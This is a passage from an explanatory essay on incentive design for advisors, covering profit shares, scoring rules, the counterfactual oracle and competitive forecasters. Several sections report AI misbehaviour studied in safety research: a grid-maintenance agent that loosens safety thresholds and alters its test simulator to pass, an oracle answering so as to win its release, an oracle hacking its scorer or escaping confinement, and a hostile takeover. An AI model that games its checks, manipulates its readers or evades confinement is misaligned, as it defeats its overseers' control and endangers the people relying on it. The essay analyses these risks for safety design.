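If the function is strictly convex, the principal can get a full and honest forecast along with the recommendation. The quadratic score would be the right payment for a principal who valued predictability for its own sake, but it fails the company because the company wants profit.

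### What a shareholder will find out

A rule that sells more shares to experts who report higher values can reward the wrong research. Suppose the expert can study either electricity prices or the solar sites. The price study is equally likely to show that solar is worth 80 or 40. Solar beats wind in both cases, so the study cannot change the decision. The site study will find a better location, which raises solar's value from 60 to 62. Under the rule in the table, the price study raises the expert's expected gain from 1,800 to 2,000, while the site study raises it only to 1,922.

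If the expert is paid a fixed share of the profit, the price study is worth nothing to the expert and the site study is worth that share of 2. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) reports that fixed shares are the only payments that get the expert to make the best recommendation without sometimes favouring research irrelevant to the decision.

An expert paid a fixed share of the profit still does too little research, because the expert bears the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. An expert with a tenth of the profit will not spend 1 on a study that would earn the company 2. Oesterheld and Conitzer look for the payment that limits the company's loss when it knows neither what research is possible nor what it costs. For one expert, that payment is half the profit. If research worth 10 costs nothing, the company pays the expert 5 more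 than it needed to. If the research costs just over 5, the expert won't do it, and the company misses a net gain of just under 5. A different share would make one of these losses larger.

With n experts, the best share for each is 1/(n + 1), and the guarantee weakens as n grows. With nine experts, each gets a tenth, and the company may lose up to nine-tenths of what the best research would have been worth. These figures describe the worst case, and a company that knows research is cheap can offer much smaller shares.

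### Several experts and the bar on short-selling

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader with bad news sells. Many markets also allow short-selling, which means selling borrowed shares to profit if their value falls. Short-selling helps the market when nobody acts on its prices, but it does harm when the company uses the experts' reports to choose a plan.

Suppose the company intends to build solar, which everyone values at 60 per share, but one expert learns that solar is really worth 20 and wind 40. If the expert has sold the company's shares short at 60, they gain 40 per share by staying silent, because the company builds solar, but only 20 by speaking up, because it switches to wind. An expert who owned shares would do better by speaking up, because each share would then be worth 40 instead of 20.

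Oesterheld and Conitzer consider schemes meant to work whatever the experts know. They show that such a scheme must pay an expert by a proper decision scoring rule if the other experts' information leaves open what that expert might believe. Such a rule never gives anyone a negative number of shares, so the scheme can't let anyone profit from the project's failure.

Because of the same result, the company can't pay experts for how much they change its mind, the way a prediction market does. Suppose one expert confirms that solar is worth 60, and another discovers that solar is nearly worthless but that wind is worth 60. The company must offer both the same expected pay, although only the second changed its decision. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest adjusting for this in advance by giving larger shares to experts whose information is likely to be more useful.

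When one expert's recommendation is final, the company can pay that expert a share of the result and pay someone else by Brier score to forecast the chosen plan's results. The forecaster cannot affect the choice, so the company gets a detailed forecast that it could not have bought from the expert.

### When the measured result leaves something out

An engineer with shares has a reason to steer events towards success, through the recommendation and any other available means. This is harmless only if the engineer's pay depends on what the company actually values.

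*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how rewarding a measured result can fail to produce the intended outcome. In its example, an electricity company has an AI agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the software still passes. The measured result improves, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

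The company could forbid both tricks once it knew about them, but it cannot list every trick in advance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares this problem to incomplete contracts in economics, which leave gaps because covering every possibility is too costly or impossible, and sometimes because the parties expect to renegotiate when they know more. The paper argues that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so designers should plan for a gap between the reward and what people want.

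Marklund and colleagues try to measure how much a designer would have to spell out. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the information a safe reward must contain:

information ≥ D / a.

Here, a is the greatest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D is larger when acceptable results are rarer among the outcomes an arbitrary objective would produce. Dividing by a reflects the need for backup plans, since the designer cannot know which good outcomes will be achievable.

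How alarming this is depends on the numbers. On a scale where a safe result scores at least 0.5 and an arbitrary objective yields about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, which is smaller than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues have far more information in mind, with terabytes needed for each acceptable outcome and millions or billions of outcomes to describe. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but a designer whose values follow a few general principles might need to specify much less.

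Their argument concerns very capable agents. They also prove that a reward with very little information can still be better than no guidance if the agent pursues it weakly enough. An engineer choosing between two sites has few ways to raise profits that would harm the company, so a crude measure may work well. Such a measure becomes more dangerous as the advisor gets better at finding unusual ways to raise it.

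### Side effects and late results

Even an advisor that never tampers with the measure may sacrifice whatever the measure leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommender system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Because attention is limited, more of one can mean less of another, and the paper models this by requiring the squares of the four amounts to total no more than 100. The system's reward counts only revenue and engagement.

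Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, which determine its reward, the total first rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The reward increases throughout, so it doesn't show when to stop.

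Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles down, it always drives the attributes left out of the reward to their minimum. There is no limit to how badly off the designer may end up if that minimum is low enough and gains in one attribute cannot make up for unlimited losses in another. They also show that a designer who revises the reward at intervals can end up better off.

Delayed results create a different problem. A wind farm may run for decades, and few advisors will wait that long for their pay, so the company may pay for milestones instead. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how even a small reward for an intermediate goal can lead an agent to pursue it instead of the final goal. In its example, an agent can earn a large reward M by reaching its final goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If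 a faulty reward function also gives the agent M/20 for every period at the intermediate goal, and a full round to the final goal takes more than 20 periods, the agent earns most by staying at the intermediate goal forever. An advisor who gets a small bonus for every year that a project is "on track" has a similar reason to prefer projects that never finish.

### Judging the result afterwards

The company does not have to define success in advance. It can wait until the wind farm is running, look at the profits, the noise, the condition of the turbines and the mood of the neighbours, and then decide how good the result was. Judging that one result is easier than comparing everything that might happen under each option, which a company that buys only forecasts has to do. Judging afterwards also avoids much of the burden in Marklund and colleagues' theorem, because nobody has to rank outcomes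 that never occur.

But the advisor then has a reason to recommend whatever the company will later judge favourably, including plans whose harms the company will not notice. If the company instead reads the forecasts and chooses for itself, the advisor is not searching for results that will win its approval. Even so, an advisor whose pay depends on the choice can look for a plan whose forecast makes a good impression. When an AI system is being trained, people can seldom judge every result, so developers often train another model to imitate those judgements. That model is again a fixed measure, and it has gaps wherever the imitation is inaccurate.

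Higher pay does not necessarily help when the advisor can influence the judge. Della Penna compares the company's actual verdict with one from an independent evaluator whom the advisor's report cannot sway. Let ε be the largest gap between the two in the probability of any verdict. Let L be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payments, m the least that an advisor would lose by lying to the independent evaluator, and D the most it could gain from the decision itself. If the company multiplies all its payments by c, honesty is the advisor's best policy whenever

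c × (m − 2Lε) > D.

If L = 1, m = 0.1, D = 0.3 and ε = 0.03, the bracket is 0.04, and the company can guarantee honesty by paying more than 7.5 times as much. If ε is 0.06 instead, the bracket is negative and no increase in pay can guarantee honesty. Della Penna gives an example in which raising the pay only makes it more profitable to please a biased judge. The company could instead use the independent evaluator in a random half of cases. That would cut ε back to 0.03, as long as the advisor could neither predict nor affect which cases were chosen.

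### When the outside stake is larger than the share

Suppose the company has a perfect measure of success, but the engineer still owns the turbine business and gains 5 if the company chooses wind. Solar is worth 60 to the company and wind 40. A 10 per cent share pays the engineer only 2 more for solar than for wind, which is less than the 5 from the turbine business, so the engineer recommends wind. The engineer gains more by recommending solar only if the share exceeds 25 per cent.

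| Engineer's share | Engineer still recommends wind if solar's lead is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 5 |

Larger shares limit the bias to closer choices, where a mistake costs the company less. Even an engineer who owned the whole project would choose wind if solar were better by less than 5. If the company knows the size of the stake, it can apply Boutilier's deduction by taking 5 off the engineer's pay whenever it builds wind. With that deduction, a 1 per cent share is enough to remove the bias.

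If the company does not know the size of the stake, it may need to offer a large share to outweigh it, but a large share also exposes the engineer to more risk. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about their average pay, which they think is reasonable when the reward is fairly small. Suppose instead that the engineer values money by its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. If wind is certain to return 40 and solar has an even chance of returning 0 or 120, an engineer paid a quarter of the result prefers wind even without the turbine business.

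Risk aversion also distorts forecasts when the advisor is paid for accuracy. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75 per cent chance of success and whose honest forecast earns 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails. If that analyst valued money by its square root, they would do best under the same quadratic rule to report about 69 per cent. Risk aversion therefore gives the company a slightly wrong number under an accuracy score, but it may lead to the wrong plan when the advisor is paid a share of the result.

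An engineer who cannot pay for losses has the opposite bias. Suppose the company gives the engineer a quarter of any gain and charges nothing for a loss. A plan with an even chance of gaining 150 or losing 100 is worth an average of 25 to the company, less than a plan certain to gain 40. But the engineer earns an average of 18.75 from the gamble and only 10 from the certain plan, so an engineer who cares about average pay recommends the gamble.

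## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads: the counterfactual oracle

An engineer who is paid for accuracy can profit from inflating the wind farm's forecast only because lenders read the figure and react to it before the company scores it. If the company sealed the forecast until the farm's first year was over, exaggerating would only lower the engineer's score, but the company would have paid for advice it never used. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests sealing only a few forecasts, picked at random after the advisor has answered, and scoring only those. The company reads the rest without paying for them.

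They call an advisor rewarded in this way a counterfactual oracle, because its best answer describes what would happen if nobody saw that answer. They designed the scheme for an AI system that can only answer questions, but might use its answers to persuade people to give it more control. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would lead to the system's release, and that release would bring the highest possible reward. If the oracle could still collect rewards after people had read its answers, it would always give an answer that led to its release.

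### How erasure works

The user asks about a quantity F that an agreed source will later report, such as a share price in three months. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will see the answer, and a random draw then decides. Usually the system gives the oracle a reward of zero, shuts it down, and only then shows people the answer. In rare cases, it hides the answer permanently, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. A program stores the hidden answer, waits for the source to report F, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

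The oracle receives its reward of zero before anyone reads the answer, so a persuasive answer cannot increase its reward for that question.

If e is the chance of erasure and o is the answer, the oracle's expected reward is

e × (expected score of o, given erasure) + (1 − e) × 0.

The oracle cannot affect e, because the draw is random, and it cannot affect F in the scored cases, because nobody sees the answer. It is therefore like a weather forecaster with no stake in the mayor's venue, who gets a proper score on an event that the forecast cannot change. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the average value of F given erasure, E(F | E).

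A decision market has to divide each score by the probability of the option taken, because the forecasts affect that probability. A counterfactual oracle's answer doesn't affect the random draw that decides whether anyone reads it, so the principal can use the score without this adjustment.

Suppose lenders who see no forecast for the wind farm offer the same terms as they would after a forecast of 50 per cent. The farm's chance of a profit is then 57 per cent, and the oracle reports 57. Lenders who read this report improve their terms slightly, which raises the chance to about 59. The report is off by two points, compared with five for the engineer who reported 67.5 per cent, and widening the gap would not increase the oracle's reward.

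Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask the oracle which result is most likely, and how likely it is. They use a proper score whose expected value rises with the probability of the named result, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by naming the most likely one. If people read the scored answers, this would also reward the oracle for making the named result happen, but an answer that stays hidden can't influence the result.

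### Twenty-six invented companies

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained an oracle to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecasts, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. When investors and consumers saw a forecast, their reactions changed the company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erased questions.

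The network's squared error fell to zero on erased questions but stayed above zero on the questions people read. This is because a fully trained network forecasts the profit each company would make if nobody read the forecast. When people do read it, the company makes 1.3 times that amount, so the squared error averages about 19 across the 26 companies.

For a company with an unread profit of 6, the profit after a forecast of p is 4.2 + 0.6p.

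| Forecast people read | Profit that follows | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 7.80 | 1.80 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.08 |
| 10.5 | 10.50 | 0 |

The counterfactual oracle announces 6. An oracle scored on the forecasts people read would do best by announcing 10.5, the only figure that comes true once it is public. An investor who wants to know how strong the company is without the publicity needs the first figure. A supplier who wants to know how much the company will earn this year needs a figure that accounts for how people react to the forecast.

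The experiment confirms that a network trained on erased questions learns the values that occur when nobody reads its answers. The result is weak evidence about safety, because a network that only learns one number per company cannot plan to manipulate anyone.

### Three variants

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle as a diagram of causes and effects. When an oracle is rewarded for forecasts that people read, one arrow runs from its answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to its reward. The counterfactual oracle's diagram has two copies of the world, the actual one, in which people read the answer, and another in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the answer's effect on the actual world doesn't change the reward.

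*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes a version in which people read every answer. The oracle chooses its answers by planning inside a model of the world where its users always see a blank screen. It must therefore predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without ever having observed it. Holtman suggests using records from times when the oracle was answering some other question, since an answer about rainfall gives investors no more information about a company's profits than a blank screen does. Because no answers are actually erased, the principal can't use real erasures to check whether the model is right.

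Armstrong removed the reward after the AI researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needed one. The oracle in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) is a program that predicts the next item in a series of observations. The series includes a special marker whenever an erasure happens. The program makes a counterfactual forecast by always predicting what would come next if the marker had just appeared. Users can also ask for a prediction without the marker and compare the two. For the company in the table, the forecasts would be 6 and 10.5, and the difference of 4.5 shows how much the forecast could be shaping its own outcome.

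### Erasure as a way to choose training data

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes the design in standard machine learning terms. In supervised learning, a model learns from questions paired with correct answers, called labels, and "online" means that it keeps learning while in use. Each question whose answer is erased becomes a training example. The label comes from what actually happens, uninfluenced by the model's answer, and a program measures how far the answer is from the label. People may see the question but not the answer.

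Christiano had already proposed much the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers usually collect labelled examples, train a model and then deploy it, and the model may do badly if the cases it handles in use differ from the examples. Under counterfactual oversight, people instead label a random sample of the cases the model handles in use, and they pick the sample only after the model has responded. If the model cannot predict which cases they will pick, it cannot behave well only on those cases. Christiano expects that cheaper methods will usually be good enough, and values this one mainly because it should still work for very capable systems.

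Wei Dai explains that Christiano intended the method for systems that do what a person would have told them to do if asked. When nobody labels a case, such a system predicts the missing instruction and follows it.

Random erasure guarantees that the answers people read are as accurate as the erased ones about what would happen if nobody read them. But it guarantees nothing about the effects of reading them. A forecast of a bank run that is accurate when erased could start a run when people read it, and training wouldn't detect this because it scores only the erased answers.

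### Warnings and plans

A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is most useful as a warning. Suppose Hudson's intensive-care unit gives no extra care when it receives no forecast. The oracle then reports the death rate without that care, which is 90 per cent. This is above the unit's 70 per cent threshold, so the patients get the care and only 20 per cent die. Holtman argues more generally that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions.

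The warning works only if nobody acts on the danger when the forecast is missing. Suppose the doctors, left to their own judgement, would give the extra care to half of these patients. The death rate after an erasure is then 55 per cent, so the oracle reports 55. If the unit sticks to its 70 per cent rule, nobody gets the extra care and 90 per cent die. The forecast is accurate about what happens when nobody reads it, but following it leads to more deaths than having no forecast. To avoid this, the unit would have to ask the oracle what happens to patients who get no extra care, and make sure that some patients whose forecasts are erased get none.

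A counterfactual oracle causes more trouble when people ask it for plans. If concertgoers ask for the fastest route home, it names the road that would be fastest if nobody had asked, and they jam that road by following the advice. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, acknowledges that a counterfactual answer may be meaningless to its readers because it describes a world they do not live in.

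One response is to choose questions for which that hardly matters. According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), the best entries for this design asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entry proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period. A good argument or correct proof is still good if people read it early, even though they will then not write it themselves.

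### Advice that somebody has to try

The program can score an answer only if what happens after an erasure shows whether the answer was right. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if doctors give the treatment and record the result after an erasure, because otherwise the oracle gets no reward for a correct answer.

*Contest* extends this to choosing among a million research projects. The funder promises that if the answer disappears, it will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. This makes the question answerable in principle, but two teams drawn at random from a million will almost never include the one the oracle named. With a shortlist of ten, the draw would include that team one time in five.

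This brings back the requirement that Chen and colleagues found for decision markets, that every option must have some chance of being tried. Erasure removes the reason to steer the decision, but it does not reveal what an untried option would have done. Even a trial may not help if the principal cares about distant results. Everitt and colleagues mention advice on securing a healthy climate a hundred years from now, which could not be scored until then.

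### What erasures cost

At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 questions produce only 100 scored answers, and the principal gets no advice on those 100 questions. Rubi and Johannes describe the training as expensive and slow, and note that it discards what the oracle could have learned from the answers people read.

Developers can reduce the number of erasures needed by first training the model on historical data, then using erasures to correct it as conditions change. They can also let one erasure cover many questions and add up the scores. This requires fewer random draws, but if the questions all concern the same week, an unusual week will distort all the labels at once. Wei Dai warns that a model may perform very badly while it is adjusting to a change.

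Rare scoring has another drawback when the advisor has an outside stake. The mayor's forecaster, who gets a kickback worth 0.02 for a forecast of 50 per cent or more, exaggerates by at most ten percentage points when the mayor scores every forecast. If the mayor scores only 1 per cent of forecasts and reads the other 99 per cent, the expected penalty falls to a hundredth of what it was, but the expected kickback hardly changes. Even a forecaster who is certain of a dry day loses only 0.005 on average by reporting 50 per cent, and gains almost 0.02. The forecaster will therefore get the hall rented however unlikely rain is.

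Paying a hundred times as much for each scored forecast would bring the exaggeration back down to ten points, and Boutilier's deduction would remove it. Erasure eliminates the bias that an accuracy payment creates when forecasts affect events, but it makes the payment less effective at reducing any bias the advisor already had. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof avoids this problem by assuming that the oracle gets nothing at all when people read its answer.

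### Forecasts that get through from elsewhere

A hidden answer leaves the world unaffected only if people don't get the same information from somewhere else. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to ask a second oracle a question whose answer was erased. If the first oracle can predict that users will do this, its best answer describes a world in which people have read the second oracle's forecast.

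Users will be tempted to break this rule because they want the answer. Rubi and Johannes expect them to rephrase the question or split it into parts, and each new answer may reveal something about the hidden one. The rule therefore has to be strict. In an example from *Contest*, if the system erases a forecast of Google's share price next month, the programmers may not ask that oracle or any other about it for a month.

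No company can enforce such a rule on its competitors. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which people can read the other oracle's forecast but not its own. Rubi and Johannes point out that the two forecasts can then be in equilibrium only at a fixed point.

Suppose two firms each run an oracle for the company that earns 6 when no forecast is read. Each firm holds its own draw to decide when to erase its oracle's forecast, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see. If the second oracle's public forecast is 6, the profit in the first oracle's erased cases is 7.8, so the first oracle learns to forecast 7.8. The second oracle's erased cases now follow a public forecast of 7.8, so it learns to forecast 8.88. The forecasts keep rising until both reach 10.5, the self-confirming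 figure that erasure was meant to avoid.

Neither oracle can raise its score by exaggerating, because its own answer is always hidden when it is scored. But the pair can still produce a bad outcome. In the earlier bank-run example, two oracles that started with forecasts a little above 60 per cent would push each other up to 90, while two that started a little below would drift down to 10, so their starting forecasts would decide whether the bank was likely to survive.

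A shared random draw that hid every oracle's answer at the same time would solve this. Separate draws would rarely hide all the answers together. If two oracles each had 1 per cent of their answers hidden, both answers would be hidden on only one question in 10,000. Rival companies would therefore have to agree to go without forecasts at the same times, and each would gain an advantage by secretly using its own.

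### When an erased world is an unusual one

The oracle's answer depends on everything that follows from an erasure, including how people react to the missing forecast. If drivers rely on a navigation system, an evening without it may be chaotic, and the oracle will forecast that chaos. A better comparison might be a world that never had oracles, but Rubi and Johannes see no way to produce training examples from one. Such a world would also be too unlike the real one for some purposes. Forecasts from a world without AI might contain useful research on AI safety, but they would be a poor guide to policies for delaying advanced AI deployment.

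They suggest replacing the hidden forecast with one from a simpler oracle that always gives the same answer. Suppose investors in the company from the table see a stand-in forecast of 10 in the scored cases. The profit is then 10.2, so the oracle learns to forecast 10.2. When investors read that forecast, the profit is 10.32, so the error falls from 1.8 to 0.12. A stand-in forecast of 2 would instead lead the oracle to forecast 5.4. Because the choice of stand-in affects the result, the oracle must have no control over that choice.

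Accidents could also make erased cases unrepresentative. Suppose the draw hides one answer in a thousand, and breakdowns during financial panics hide another one in a thousand. If the program scores both kinds, half of the oracle's training examples come from panics, and its everyday forecasts will be far too gloomy. The program should therefore score only the answers that the draw selected.

### Protecting the score

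Armstrong and O'Rourke's guarantee assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring program. In a comment on Wei Dai's post, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that the program is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle. Making it hard to hack is difficult for the same reason that confining the oracle is, because both rely on a barrier to stop a system that is looking for a way through.

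Wei Dai's first reply was that a program which stores a number and subtracts it from another gives an oracle much less to attack than a human judge does. This argument is strong for forecasts of prices or death rates. It is weaker for text, such as the predicted forum posts, because the program would need another AI model to judge how similar two texts are, and an oracle might find wording that this second model scores wrongly. Wei Dai later accepted that simplicity was not enough, since an oracle that broke out of its confinement could change the label instead. Developers need a model that answers as if it had no influence on the label, even when it has some.

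The scoring system also has to survive the events the oracle is asked to predict. One entry in *Contest* proposed using an oracle to predict crimes, and noted that it would never learn to predict one that destroyed the scoring system. Suppose an attack on the system happens in 20 of every 100 erased cases, and disables the scorer in 15 of them. The program can score only the other 85 cases, which include 5 failed attacks, so the oracle reports a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 20. Users could treat even a small predicted chance of a failed attack as a warning, but an oracle trained this way will still underestimate the risk of disasters severe enough to stop the scoring.

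### Answers that work on their readers

Giving the oracle zero reward for answers people read removes its reason to influence readers only if it cares about nothing beyond the current question. If it also cared about its later scores, it could use the answers people read to get itself easier questions. Rubi and Johannes point out that this would be true even if each answer were formally about a world in which nobody read it. Caring about later questions works like the forecaster's kickback, because the oracle gains from influencing people when they read its answer and loses score only in the rare cases when they don't.

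Whether training produces such an interest depends partly on the method. A commenter on Wei Dai's post described a procedure that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and scrambles it when it fails. Although this procedure checks only the current answer, models that made their future questions easier would last longest. Christiano replied that most methods in use do not select across questions in this way. Even so, erasure cannot rule out that a model will develop aims its training never rewarded.

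An oracle with no aims could also pass on a harmful message, because an accurate prediction of a dangerous text can be as dangerous as the text. One entry in *Contest* proposed asking the oracle to predict the most useful note that its users would write to themselves a week later if it stayed silent. The entrant then realised that this carried a risk, though a speculative one. If a hostile AI system took over during that week, it could write the note, and an accurate oracle would deliver it to people in the world where the takeover had not yet happened.

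Short answers limit these risks. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe. It can earn rewards for answers people read, so it can still make a prediction come true by announcing it. A counterfactual oracle restricted to such a list would get no reward for influencing readers and would have little scope to do so. The restriction must also cover series of answers, because several harmless answers can add up to a harmful message.

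### Which questions it can answer

A counterfactual oracle passes the test of honest reporting for any quantity that a secure program can measure after the oracle's answer is erased, provided the oracle has no outside stake and no other forecast replaces the hidden one. Its answer is an honest prediction of what happens if nobody reads it. The answer is also a fixed point, meaning it stays accurate once read, only when reading it doesn't affect the outcome, as with the weather or the proof of a theorem.

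The design fails the test of giving the best recommendation, because a forecast of what happens without advice does not compare the principal's options. To compare them, the principal must try each option in some of the erased cases. The exception is a decision that cannot affect the event, like the mayor's choice of venue, for which an accurate forecast is enough.

The counterfactual oracle does best on the test of steering. Under the same conditions, an oracle that cares only about its score on the current question has no reason to make the event more predictable or to prefer a panic to a calm week. The design therefore best suits short-term warnings about what will happen if nobody acts, since nobody did act in the cases where its answer was erased.

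## Scoring two forecasters against each other

Conditional forecasts let the principal compare options, which a counterfactual oracle's answers do not. But a lone forecaster can talk the principal out of an option with a false forecast and never be penalized, because no one tries that option. Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters about every option and rewarding each for being more accurate than the others. The principal can then always take the best option and never has to choose at random.

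### What the subtraction removes

Each forecaster predicts what would happen under every action. The principal chooses an action, observes the outcome, and scores only the forecasts for that action. Forecaster i receives

s(pᵢ, x) − (sum of s(pⱼ, x) over the other forecasters) / (n − 1),

where s is a strictly proper score, x is the outcome, pᵢ is forecaster i's prediction for the action taken, and n is the number of forecasters. In words, each earns its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments always add up to zero.

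With two forecasters, the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event of probability q, the first forecaster's expected pay is

2(p₂ − q)² − 2(p₁ − q)².

Under an ordinary quadratic score, a forecaster also scores higher when the event is more predictable. Here both forecasters predict the same event, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of predictability and leaves only the difference between their errors. A forecaster therefore gains nothing by steering the principal towards a predictable action, because doing so raises the rival's score by the same amount.

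Kilgour and Gerchak introduced this payment in 2004, in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, as a way to run bets among several people or to survey forecasters on a fixed budget. Hudson later combined it with a rule for choosing between actions.

### Following the more favourable forecast

When the forecasters disagree about an action, Hudson's principal believes the more favourable forecast. If one gives wind a 30 per cent chance of profit and the other gives it 50, the company uses 50. It then takes the action that looks best on this basis.

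Suppose solar has a 50 per cent chance of profit, wind has a 25 per cent chance, and the company uses the logarithmic score. A forecaster considers claiming that solar's chance is 20 per cent while telling the truth about wind.

| Forecaster | Says of solar | Company takes | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, honest | 50% | solar | −0.69 |
| Alone, disparaging solar | 20% | wind | −0.56 |
| With an honest rival, honest | 50% | solar | 0 |
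| With an honest rival, disparaging solar | 20% | solar | −0.22 |

The lone forecaster gains from the lie, just as under the Brier score. With an honest rival, the company still sees a 50 per cent forecast for solar and chooses solar, so the liar has the worse forecast. A lie that changed the decision would not help either, because the company would then score both forecasters on wind, where the liar could at best tie.

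Hudson proves a general version for two or more forecasters who all know the true probabilities. Honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew those probabilities, and the forecasts for that action are honest. In the intensive-care example, the patients therefore get the extra care.

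An honest forecaster never expects to lose, whichever action the principal takes, because no rival's report can have a higher expected score than the truth. The payments add up to zero, so in equilibrium every forecaster must expect exactly zero. To rule out a bad equilibrium, the proof therefore only has to show that one forecaster could expect to earn more than zero.

Suppose both forecasters oversell wind at 60 per cent, so the company takes it. If one lowers its forecast to the true 25, the company still takes wind because the other forecasts 60, and the honest forecaster expects to earn 0.25. Or suppose both undersell solar at 20 per cent. If one reports the true 50, the company switches to solar, and that forecaster expects to earn 0.22. A principal who believed the lower forecast would ignore the correction on solar, so both forecasters could keep underselling it without penalty.

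A principal may be reluctant to ignore the less favourable forecast. Hudson shows that averaging the two also works, provided the principal's ranking of two gambles doesn't change when both are mixed with the same third gamble. Averaging can fail with more than two forecasters. If ten forecasters say that solar has no chance and wind has a 25 per cent chance, one dissenter can lift solar's average to at most 10 per cent, too little to change the decision. In an earlier version of the paper, Hudson notes that a group of all but one could change it. Nine forecasters who reported solar honestly would raise its average to 45 per cent and profit at the tenth's expense.

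### Why the scores must add up to zero

Hudson also proves that no other symmetric payment can achieve this for every principal with a consistent ranking of outcomes. The principal can add a term that depends only on the rivals' forecasts, but the rest of the payment must have the form above. A payment is symmetric if it treats all outcomes alike, so nobody has to specify in advance which outcomes are good. A share of the profit is not symmetric, so it can lead to the best action even with only one advisor. Hudson concludes that developers are unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

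Ordinary competition does not give forecasters a reason to report honestly. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards zero or one. Suppose both believe that a wind farm has a 70 per cent chance of profit, and the rival reports 70. A forecaster who reports 71 will win whenever the farm makes a profit, which is 70 per cent of the time. Hudson's payment removes this incentive because it depends on the margin between the two scores. The forecaster who reports 71 wins by a little when the farm makes a profit, loses by more when it doesn't, and is slightly behind on average. But developers who kept whichever model won a single comparison would still be rewarding exaggeration.

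### Forecasts for the actions not taken

The theorem guarantees an honest forecast only for the chosen action. In the example, a forecaster could say that wind has a 40 per cent chance without losing anything, since the company would still choose solar.

A rival can exploit such errors, which limits how large they can be. If one forecaster gives wind a 1 per cent chance, the other can claim 51 per cent, which makes the company choose wind. Both figures are wrong, but under the logarithmic score 1 per cent is much further from the truth, so the rival wins. In equilibrium, forecasts for wind can therefore range from about 8 to 50 per cent. Under the quadratic score, which penalises overconfidence less, they can fall to zero.

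A principal can get honest forecasts for more of the actions by randomising. Decision markets require some chance of taking every action, however bad, but Hudson proves that competing forecasters will be honest about any action the principal might take, even if the principal rules out the others completely. The principal's method of randomising must meet mild conditions, such as never ruling out an action because its forecast improved. A hospital could therefore draw lots between two good treatments without having to withhold care.

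The principal could also get honest forecasts about every action by always taking an action on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. No forecaster could then get away with a false forecast. Hudson warns that this rule is very fragile, because small errors in the forecasts would make the forecasters disagree slightly about everything, and the principal would end up choosing at random.

### Searching through many actions

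Conditional forecasts remove a prediction's influence only if the actions are specific enough. Hudson describes a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster can still push the diner towards ordering something cheap by predicting a disappointing meal. Listing every dish at every restaurant would solve this but require a great many forecasts.

Hudson's solution is to split the actions into two halves and ask the forecasters what will happen if the final choice comes from each half. The principal keeps the better half, splits it again, and continues until one action is left. A thousand actions take about ten comparisons. The forecasters can work backwards from the last comparison, where the principal picks the better of two single actions. The honest forecast for any group of actions is therefore the forecast for the best action in it.

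A single comparison can be enough. The principal first asks a forecaster rewarded for ordinary accuracy to predict which action the search would end with. The principal then asks the competing forecasters to compare that action with all the others taken together.

### The toy experiments

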